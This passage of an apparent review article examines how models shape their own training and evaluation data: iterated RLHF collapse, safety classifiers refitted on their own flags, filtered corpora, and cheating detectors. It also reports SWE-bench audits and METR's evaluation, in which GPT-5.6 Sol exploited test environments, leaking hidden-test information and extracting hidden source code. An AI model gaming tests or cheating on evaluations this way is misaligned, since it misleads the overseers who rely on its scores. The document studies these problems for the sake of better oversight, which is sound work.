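Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about the standard procedure. They model it as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting to the policy's outputs. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after the refit, and J for the policy's average score minus the penalty. The full effect of a small change in θ is

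dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the standard gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which standard algorithms omit, is the parameter-steering term. It measures how the policy's outputs change the next reward model and therefore its later scores.

This term rewards the policy for outputs that raise its later scores, but it shouldn't encourage manipulation if the labels are accurate, as Gauthier and colleagues assume. The refit then lowers the score of an overrated output and raises the score of an underrated one. In the simplest version, where each label gives an output's true value U, the correction is proportional to U − r, where r is the current score. An output with a true value of 1 gets a penalty if its score is 3 and a bonus if its score is 0. If the labellers overrate the same outputs as the reward model, the correction doesn't penalise those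 outputs.

Without the steering term, the policy can concentrate on outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may then reinforce the errors, or correct them only after the policy has moved on to other overrated outputs. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. Their derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, like a bowl with a single minimum. They tested this assumption in a small neural network, and it failed at all 81 points they examined. They don't think this invalidates their approach, because a simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from their formula.

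In that simulation, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions. The reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent outputs in each of 4,000 rounds. With standard training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached that point.

Two simpler changes also worked. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past output brought standard training close to the best point. Keeping only the latest 500 outputs didn't reliably help. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent the true values.

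They also trained a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters, with and without the correction. Another language model then compared the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Version of the correction | Wins over standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
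| Estimates the error from the reward model's last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The stronger version uses the simulated true preferences every time it selects an output for training, which real developers can't do. The other version is practical, but the evidence for it is weak. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs, since all runs used the same random seed.

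Another limitation is that the "true preferences" in this experiment reflect the probability that an untrained copy of the Llama model assigns to an answer, not whether the answer is true. The experiment also compares trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that standard training made the original model worse. Gauthier and colleagues describe the language-model experiments as a proof of concept.

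### Why the two studies differ

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can lead to collapse. Most of the disagreement probably comes from their settings:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best setting | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 long ones | 4,000 short ones | 500, with one prompt each |
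| Data for each refit | All comparisons so far | Latest 50 outputs | Latest four comparisons |
| Policy at the start of a round | Reset | Continued | Continued |
| Reward model | Retrained from the same base model | Two layers of 32 units | Only the last layer changes |

The results are similar where the settings overlap. The collapse in the small network largely disappears with a larger reward model or a full history of data, and Wolf and colleagues' policies did badly when continued without a reset.

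Resets may be enough without pooling. Wolf and colleagues used resets and trained the reward model on only the newest comparisons, and they still saw clear improvements over a single round. Gauthier and colleagues varied the reward model's capacity and the amount of stored data but didn't test resets, so it is unclear whether a reset would have prevented the collapse in their simulation.

### Reweighting old comparisons

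New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones with importance weighting. The weight of a comparison is how much more likely the current policy π is to write the two answers than the starting policy π₀ was:

w = π(y₀|x)π(y₁|x) / (π₀(y₀|x)π₀(y₁|x)).

As the number of comparisons grows, the weighted fit approaches the best approximation for the current policy's answers. Ideally, developers would refit the reward model after every policy update, but this takes too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it only occasionally. They report better results than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks, without any new labels. They caution that the correction doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

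In the example with padded answers, a comparison between a padded and a plain answer gets a weight of 4.1, and one between two padded answers gets 225. Only one in 400 original comparisons is between two padded answers, so the new fit may depend heavily on one or two labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Long texts make the weights more extreme. If the new policy makes each word of a 100-word answer 5% more likely, the ratio for that answer is about 130, and the weight for a pair of such answers is about 17,000. Developers can flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 reduces 17,000 to about 130 but introduces some bias.

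The method also can't restore lost coverage. In the example, a comparison between a concise and a plain answer gets a weight of 0.01 because the current policy hardly ever writes concise answers. The weights fit the reward model to what the policy writes now, and further reduce the influence of labels that could show which kinds of answers the policy was wrong to stop writing.

Language models give every answer some probability, so in theory the weights can correct for any answer. But an answer with a tiny probability won't appear in the data, so the weights can't correct for it.

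### Keeping only comparisons close to the policy

In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) propose Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning, which filters a fixed set of comparisons instead of weighting it. They pause training and have the policy answer the prompts in the data set. They then keep the comparisons whose existing answers are closest in style to the policy's own, refit the reward model to them and resume training. To measure closeness, they convert each text into a list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the lists.

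They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, keeping 2,000 of about 75,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. Another language model judged which answers were more helpful. The win rates after the second round, against policies trained with unfiltered data, were:

| Answers that must resemble the policy's | Against 2,000 random comparisons | Against 75,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
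| Both | 55% | 41% |
| The preferred one in half the data, the rejected one in the other half | 53% | 55% |
| The rejected one | 57% | 55% |
| The preferred one | 59% | 41% |

All four filters did better than a random sample of the same size, and two did better than the much larger data set. But the filter that did best against the random sample did badly against the larger set, and the one that did worst against the random sample did well. Each figure comes from 1,000 judgements, so its sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points. The reversal more likely comes from differences between training runs or from the judge, so it is hard to say which filter is better.

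The last two filters also select on outcomes, because they depend on which answer people preferred. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons, exactly one answer resembles the policy's, and that people prefer that answer in 50 of them. A filter that requires the preferred answer to resemble the policy's keeps only those 50 comparisons. A reward model fitted to them would learn that people always prefer the policy's style.

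Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that their study was limited to two rounds, a small model and an automated judge. Differences in data may explain why their results seem to conflict with the finding of Wolf and colleagues that more comparisons help most. Wolf and colleagues pooled answers from successive versions of one policy, while Krishna and Sahoo started from a large collection of other models' answers, many of which may have been less relevant.

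### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, derive a general condition under which repeated retraining settles down. They study models whose predictions change the data they later face, as in the earlier example of a bank whose interest rates cause defaults. In each round, the analyst fits the model to the data that resulted from using the previous one. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

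ε < γ/L.

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the model's parameters. The loss has curvature of at least γ, and L limits how quickly its gradient can change. The loop gain is at most εL/γ, so the condition keeps it below 1.

In their coin-tossing example, a feature x equals 1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx for heads. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so it depends partly on the prediction. Each refit gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, with a gain of ε. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the first three refits give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and θ converges to 0.25.

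A value of one third gives a lower average loss than this stable model does, because it makes the tosses more predictable. Retraining moves away from that value because each refit treats the latest data as fixed.

A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), notes that convergence doesn't require a model that can represent the truth. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may then not exist or may be hard to compute.

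Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to iterated RLHF by treating each reward model as producing data through the policy trained with it. They conclude that the condition generally fails because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

The penalty β limits this sensitivity. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting policy, and the first one's score moves from 0.1 below the second's to 0.1 above it. The first answer's share under the optimal policy rises from 47.5% to 52.5% with β = 1, and from 0.7% to 99.3% with β = 0.02. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001 in their experiments. If training had reached its optimum, a score difference of 0.001 would have made the higher-scoring answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

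In the length example, a stronger penalty of 2(x − 1)² would change the gain from −1.25 to −0.5. The loop would then settle even with only the newest comparisons. However, it would settle at 133 words, which is further from the best length of 200 than the 156 words the weaker penalty allows.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Iterated RLHF differs from the bank's interest rate because it changes which answers people see and can leave their opinion of any given answer unchanged. If those opinions stay the same, the reward model can represent them, and the comparisons cover all the relevant kinds of answer, then the best fit is the same in every round. With enough labels, the reward model then converges however much the policy changes between rounds.

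## Safety classifiers and filters on training data

In iterated RLHF, people judge every comparison that the reward model trains on. Safety classifiers get less help. These models decide whether a message, an answer or an image breaks a company's rules, and people check only a small share of their decisions, often just the items they flag. A classifier's decisions can reach its successor's training data by three routes:

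| Route | What happens | Earlier mechanism | What engineers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed traffic | Reviewers label flagged messages, which join the training data | One-sided labels | Steady precision and steady or falling flag counts, with no count of misses |
| Filtered corpus | The classifier removes documents, and the next classifier is built on a model trained on the rest | Selection on inputs that leaves some kinds of item uncovered | Good results on test data from the same filtered corpus |
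| Dropped episodes | Engineers discard training episodes flagged as cheating and refit the detector to the rest | Masking | Flag counts near zero while undetected cheating spreads |

The number of flags can fall because there is less harm or because the classifier misses more of it. Users who adapt will also shift toward content the classifier misses.

### Flagged traffic that returns as training data

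Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 messages a day, 900 of them harmful, and misses another 100 harmful ones. Then 500 harmful messages of a new kind start arriving each day, and the classifier misses them all. It still blocks 1,000 messages a day, and its precision, the share of blocked messages that are harmful, is still 90%. But its recall, the share of harmful messages that it blocks, has fallen from 90% to 60%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, likewise note that a classifier's block rate doesn't reflect the harm it misses.

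OpenAI did not rely on flags alone for an early moderation classifier. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how the company repeatedly drew a large random sample of its traffic, scored it with the latest model and picked items for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the data matched real traffic,
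- at random from the items that scored above a threshold,
- from the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

Purely random sampling would have found too little undesired content. In a comparison, such content appeared in 3.4% of randomly chosen samples and about 40% of those chosen with the mixed strategy. Hateful threats appeared in 0.03% and 0.67% respectively, so a batch of 2,000 samples would contain on average fewer than one with random sampling and about 13 with the mixed strategy. After three rounds of about 2,000 new labels each, the mixed strategy had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category.

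The mixed strategy changes the proportions of the data, and Markov and colleagues did not intend their weights to restore them. They weighted each group of samples in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. This makes the training data more varied, but only the random part can show how common each kind of harm is in real traffic.

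Sampling uncertain items also does little to catch confident mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. It set aside the half each model was least confident about, as if for human review, and measured the error rate on the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17% to 8%. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of the harmful items, it fell only from 32% to 25%.

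OpenAI's checks on its human labels had a similar gap. In each category, auditors re-examined ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model gave a more than 50% probability of being undesired. They used the second group to estimate how much undesired content the annotators had missed. An item that the annotator labelled harmless and the model scored at 50% or below could not enter either group. Markov and colleagues also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and looked for labels that disagreed with the predictions of the model trained on the other half. Like the split-half fitting described earlier, this can find mistakes confined to one half but not those that both halves share.

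OpenAI ran into one-sided labels again when it built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. Its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that labelling flagged images reduced false positives but did not help find the harmful images that the classifier missed. The engineers therefore trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known harmful images these versions tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those. Because this search starts from known misses, it can still overlook a kind of harmful image that resembles nothing in the labelled data.

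### What Anthropic found among unflagged conversations

Anthropic examined its safety classifiers with a method that didn't depend on their flags. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system in *Clio* that summarises conversations with language models and groups similar ones into clusters. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratings account for about half of the variance in flag rates.

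The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. These percentages only approximate recall, because some conversations in a cluster may have been acceptable. Claude may have refused the requests that the classifiers missed, so a missed flag doesn't mean that it gave a harmful answer.

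Assumed-harmless training, which labels every unflagged item harmless, could affect such clusters very differently. Suppose every conversation in both clusters breaks the rules and the next classifier can't distinguish between conversations within a cluster. With a 50% threshold, it would flag all of the novels and none of the role-play. This example is hypothetical, and Tamkin and colleagues don't describe Anthropic training its classifiers this way.

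They also found false positives, including advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

The ratings are not completely independent evidence, because they came from another of Anthropic's models. If Claude and the classifiers both label a harmful conversation harmless, the comparison shows no disagreement. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and is unsuitable for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

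### Filtering the corpus of the next classifier

A filter on a corpus usually selects on inputs, since it keeps or removes each document based on its content. The next model may then have too few examples of what the filter removed. Many safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned for moderation. If the underlying model was trained on a filtered corpus, the classifier may start out worse at recognising the kind of material that was removed.

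Some indirect evidence supports this concern. Sandoval and Topcu trained small add-on models, called probes, to read a classifier's internal state and estimate whether its verdict was wrong. Reversing the verdicts that were probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content the classifiers had missed, depending on the classifier and the data set. They argue this works because pretraining on a general corpus leaves the model with more information than its safety verdict uses. A heavily filtered corpus might leave it with less, but they didn't test this, and good labelled examples during fine-tuning might make up for the loss.

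Filtering can also remove data that nobody intended to remove. The DALL·E 2 filters discarded about 5% of the images, most of which did not break the rules, because the engineers had set the thresholds to miss as little harmful content as possible. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. When the engineers prompted a test model trained on the filtered data for "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, a stronger bias than in a model trained on the unfiltered data. They suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again raises the possibility of classifier bias for the next version.

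Those percentages imply that mentions of women fell by 8.5% relative to mentions of men. As with repeated trimming, the effect of further filtering depends on whether each round starts from the full data or from the survivors. If the engineers filtered the original collection again for each new model, with equally biased filters, the shift would stay at 8.5%. If they filtered the surviving images each time, and each pass had the same effect, the shift would reach 23% after three passes.

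OpenAI offset the shift by reweighting. The engineers trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data set, and gave each remaining image the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values.

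The engineers chose a simple classifier for this. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and give every remaining image the same weight, because the filter was certain to keep each of them. A simpler classifier recognises only broad categories, so it gives more weight to the remaining images in categories that lost many images. Like other importance weights, these can't restore a category that the filter removed completely. A team that deletes whatever its filter removes also can't compute the weights later, because the method requires the unfiltered data.

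In some two-stage filters, documents that the first stage misses never reach the second. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, for example, filtered text related to biological risks out of a language model's training data. A search for about 6,000 terms approved the roughly 90% of documents that contained fewer than two of them, and only the rest went to a classifier trained on scientific papers and text from another language model. If the search catches 90% of the relevant documents and the classifier catches 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%, but a test on only the documents that reached the classifier would show 95%.

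This filter doesn't form a refit loop by itself, because the researchers built the classifier from ModernBERT, a separate model that the filtering did not affect. A laboratory could protect its classifiers the same way, by building them on a model that is trained on unfiltered text and never released.

### Dropping episodes flagged as cheating

Each attempt a policy makes at a task during reinforcement learning is called an episode. The policy cheats if it earns the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Engineers can run a detector on the episodes and drop the ones it flags, so that the policy doesn't learn from them. If they then refit the detector to the remaining episodes as examples of honest work, it learns to treat any cheating it missed as normal.

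The policy makes the problem worse because it learns to repeat whatever earned a reward. In an invented example, 800 of 10,000 episodes are obvious cheats and 200 are subtle ones. The detector catches 90% of the obvious cheats and 10% of the subtle ones, and never flags honest work. Cheats earn more reward, so each kind that stays in the data becomes 1.5 times as common, relative to honest work, in the next round. After the first refit, the detector no longer catches any subtle cheats.

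| Round | Obvious cheats | Subtle cheats | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 740 |
| 1 | 128 | 288 | 115 |
| 2 | 19 | 430 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 632 | 3 |

Total cheating falls at first, from 1,000 episodes to about 415, but rises to 635 by the third round. The engineers might still conclude that they have solved the problem, because flags fall by more than 99% and every flag is correct.

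If the engineers never refitted the detector, subtle cheats would still spread, reaching 518 in the third round. But flags would fall only to 54 before rising to 69 in the fourth round. Running an old version of the detector alongside the new one is therefore useful, even if the new one is better overall.

The refit can also cause false alarms. If the detector flags episodes that are unusually far from the rest, and the engineers set its threshold from the spread of the episodes they kept, the threshold can shrink as it does in repeated trimming. The detector may then flag unusual but honest solutions.

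The engineers can avoid much of this by dropping flagged episodes from the policy's training data but keeping them, with their labels, in the detector's. They can also audit the episodes that pass. If auditors can recognise subtle cheats, a random check of 50 passed episodes in the third round has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The example shows how the loop could work, but not how often it happens in real training.

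### Updating a classifier with fresh labels

OpenAI's accounts date from 2022 and Anthropic's from 2024, and both companies may since have changed how they update their classifiers. Sandoval and Topcu propose a more recent procedure. A company writes its own safety policy and adds their probes to an existing classifier. It then monitors how often the probes estimate that a verdict is wrong. An alarm goes off if that rate stays above its normal level, and the repair then has three steps:

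1. The company labels fresh items from the current mix of traffic, which neither the classifier nor the probes have trained on.
2. It uses some of these items to refit the probes and others to calibrate their probabilities.
3. It tests the new probes on a separate set of labelled items, and accepts them only if recall and over-blocking are close to their values before the change.

If no update passes, the company labels more items, up to a fixed budget. If that also fails, it fine-tunes the classifier itself.

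The fresh labels cover traffic that the classifier passed as well as traffic that it blocked, so they can contradict both kinds of decision.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier. They simulated changes in traffic by adding ten categories of harm that the probes had not trained on, with ten runs for each. The repair met the standard within the label budget in 79 of the 100 runs, and in 87 when only the available data limited the labelling.

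The alarm went off in all 100 runs of a separate test, but in the median run the added category had already reached 11.5% of traffic. Real harms can be far rarer than that, and Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts. The alarm also depends on the classifier's internal state, and Sandoval and Topcu note that it can miss a decline in accuracy that leaves the monitored rates unchanged, so a regular random audit is still necessary.

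After a successful repair, the monitor uses the new mix of traffic as its baseline. That baseline includes any harm the updated system still misses, so the same amount of missed harm later would not set off the alarm.

A language model labeled the data in these experiments by applying the written policy. Its labels agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.77 on one data set and 0.84 on the other (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If that model and the classifier make the same kind of error, the repair will not correct it.

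### What moderation benchmarks measure

On benchmarks, models used for moderation make very different kinds of mistakes. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, nearly the reverse of OLMo-2-7B, which flagged 10% of harmless items. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses involve harms it wasn't designed to detect.

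Hu doesn't break the results down by social group or dialect. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared four commercial classifiers on comments that mention different groups. The gaps in flag rates were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's classifier had the largest gap of the four. One of their two measures compares flag rates without accounting for whether the comments were toxic, so a gap could partly reflect differences between the comments. The other adjusts for how positively or negatively a comment portrays the group, and its gaps were also largest for sexual orientation. They add that OpenAI requires customers to screen their data with its classifier before fine-tuning GPT models, so a biased classifier could also affect what those models learn.

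Biased false alarms are easier to correct in a refit loop than misses, because reviewers see the false alarms. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, many of which paired the same negative wording with groups of people and with harmless objects. A measure that combines precision and recall on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

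Misses that depend on meaning may last longer. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models to judge offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions separately. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language and to overlook implied hostility. On one set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of items with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. On another data set it caught 90% of items with harmful intent, so the weakness varies by data set. The exact figures are less reliable because the reference labels came from another language model's scores.

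Safety classifiers are harder to assess in languages other than English. Only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in other languages, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that multilingual safety benchmarks remain scarce.

These benchmarks measure a model's errors at one point in time. A classifier could make the same errors because of its original training data, its policy or its threshold, without training on its own decisions. To detect a loop, researchers would have to test successive versions on the same items, know which data each version trained on, and compare them with a version that also trained on randomly audited traffic. None of the studies of safety classifiers described above does this for a deployed system, so they show that the conditions for a loop exist but not that a loop has made a deployed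 classifier worse.

### Privacy and cost

The main objection to randomly auditing unflagged traffic is that most of it comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and the company has no flag to justify reading their conversations. These may include medical, legal or business secrets, and users may stop trusting a service if they think strangers are reading what they write.

Companies can reduce the intrusion. OpenAI masked personal information in its random samples before scoring them. In Clio's general studies of usage, analysts see descriptions of clusters instead of conversations, and the system discards clusters that involve too few accounts or conversations. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

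This protection can hide rare kinds of misuse, which may form only small clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and allows the results to be linked to individual accounts. It limits access to a small number of authorised staff and doesn't penalise users automatically on the basis of a cluster. The privacy results for the general studies don't apply to these investigations, so users have to rely more on the company's internal rules.

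Cost is a weaker objection. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person spending one minute on each conversation would need nearly 1,700 hours. But automated ratings can't fully replace human reviewers, because the model producing them may share the classifier's mistakes.

Combining the two requires much less reading. A model rates a random sample of traffic, and people read many of the conversations with high ratings and a smaller random share of the rest. That smaller share could reveal a shared blind spot. The doubly robust estimator described earlier can combine the ratings and the human labels to estimate all the missed harm.

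Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio, including organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. Those customers would have to audit their own traffic.

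## Evaluation sets, audits and judges shaped by the models they test

Testing successive models on the same items is a good way to detect a loop, but only if the test itself is fair to each model. A model's own output can affect the data that later measure it in four ways:

- Test designers keep the questions that a model got wrong.
- Auditors check the grading only where a model failed.
- Evaluators exclude runs that a detector flagged as cheating.
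- The judge that scores the answers comes from the same family as the model that wrote them.

Keeping, checking or excluding items because of how a model did on them is selection on outcomes. A judge related to the model being tested supplies verdicts that may favour that model, somewhat like pseudo-labels, but it doesn't remove data.

### Auditing only the failures

Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming tasks, and a model truly solves 400 of them. The automatic grader rejects 20 right answers and accepts 20 wrong ones.

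| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 380 | 20 |
| Grader rejects | 20 | 80 |

The recorded score is 400 out of 500, or 80%, which is correct because the grader's mistakes cancel out. The developers then audit the 100 recorded failures and restore the 20 right answers among them. Each correction is justified, but the score rises to 84%, which is too high. If they audited the passes as well, they would also remove the 20 wrong answers, and the score would stay at 80%.

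Deleting the 20 tasks with overly strict grading has nearly the same effect as restoring the answers. The score becomes 400 out of 480, or 83.3%, although the model actually solved only 79.2% of the remaining tasks.

Developers understandably start with the failures, which are fewer and may show what to improve. But they can audit the passes without reading all 400. If they check 100 at random, they will find five wrong answers on average. Each one represents four wrong answers among all the passes, so they would subtract about 20 from the corrected total and get back to 80%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

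### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. A task counts as solved if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. These 82 tasks fall into three groups:

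- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other seven tasks had various other flaws.

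The flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the 362 tasks outside the audit. The model consistently passed those, so their tests can't have rejected all of its correct solutions, and overly strict tests are probably much rarer among them. But the audit provides very little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, because a lenient test makes a task easier to pass, which tends to keep it out of the audit.

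Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, said in an earlier review that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low. As of September 2026, Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which still includes an earlier estimate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. OpenAI found more flawed tasks than that among the difficult ones alone, although the two organisations may count different things as errors.

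METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review solutions that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers came from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. METR concluded that many of the solutions would not be merged into the projects. This suggests that the pass rate overstates how often models produce usable code, though some of the rejected solutions may work, since a maintainer can reject working code for its style or design.

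OpenAI also found it suspicious that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details for some tasks, so those tasks had evidently been in their training data.

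OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but The Decoder reports that the company later withdrew its recommendation after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. An audit of failures alone would miss this copying, because it lets models pass tasks they would otherwise fail.

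### Excluding runs flagged as cheating

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

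METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs:

| Treatment of flagged runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
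|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

Discarding the flagged runs is also a form of selection and can bias the measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on 50. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats only when it can't solve a task, the correct rate is 30%. The 60% rate is correct only if the model could have honestly solved 60% of the tasks it cheated on. Evaluators can't tell from the honest runs which of these is the case.

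In METR's evaluation, discarding runs also left no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

The detector's errors add to the uncertainty. An undetected cheat counts as a success under all three methods, so even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high. A false alarm lowers the estimate when METR counts flagged runs as failures. Evaluators could get the missing outcomes by repairing the environment and repeating the flagged tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

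METR judged the model using other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that its abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### Test questions chosen because a model failed them

When models approach the maximum score on a test, designers often look for harder questions. Adversarial filtering makes a test harder by removing the questions that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite to filter a set of commonsense questions.

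The main purpose of adversarial filtering is to remove questions that a model can answer from accidental patterns in the data. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on several data sets, including SNLI, where a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 72% of the time, which should be impossible without such patterns.

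AFLite works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the data, use it to convert each of the other questions into a list of numbers, and set the small part aside.
2. Split the remaining questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and use it to predict the answers in the other.
3. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
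4. Remove a fixed number of the most predictable questions, provided that their scores exceed a threshold, and return to step 2.

The process stops when too few questions exceed the threshold or the data set reaches its minimum size. It is a refit loop in which classifiers train only on the questions that were difficult for earlier classifiers. As with split-half fitting, no classifier predicts the answer to a question it trained on.

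Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different adversaries, then trained and tested models on the remaining data:

| Adversary | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM, an older model | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

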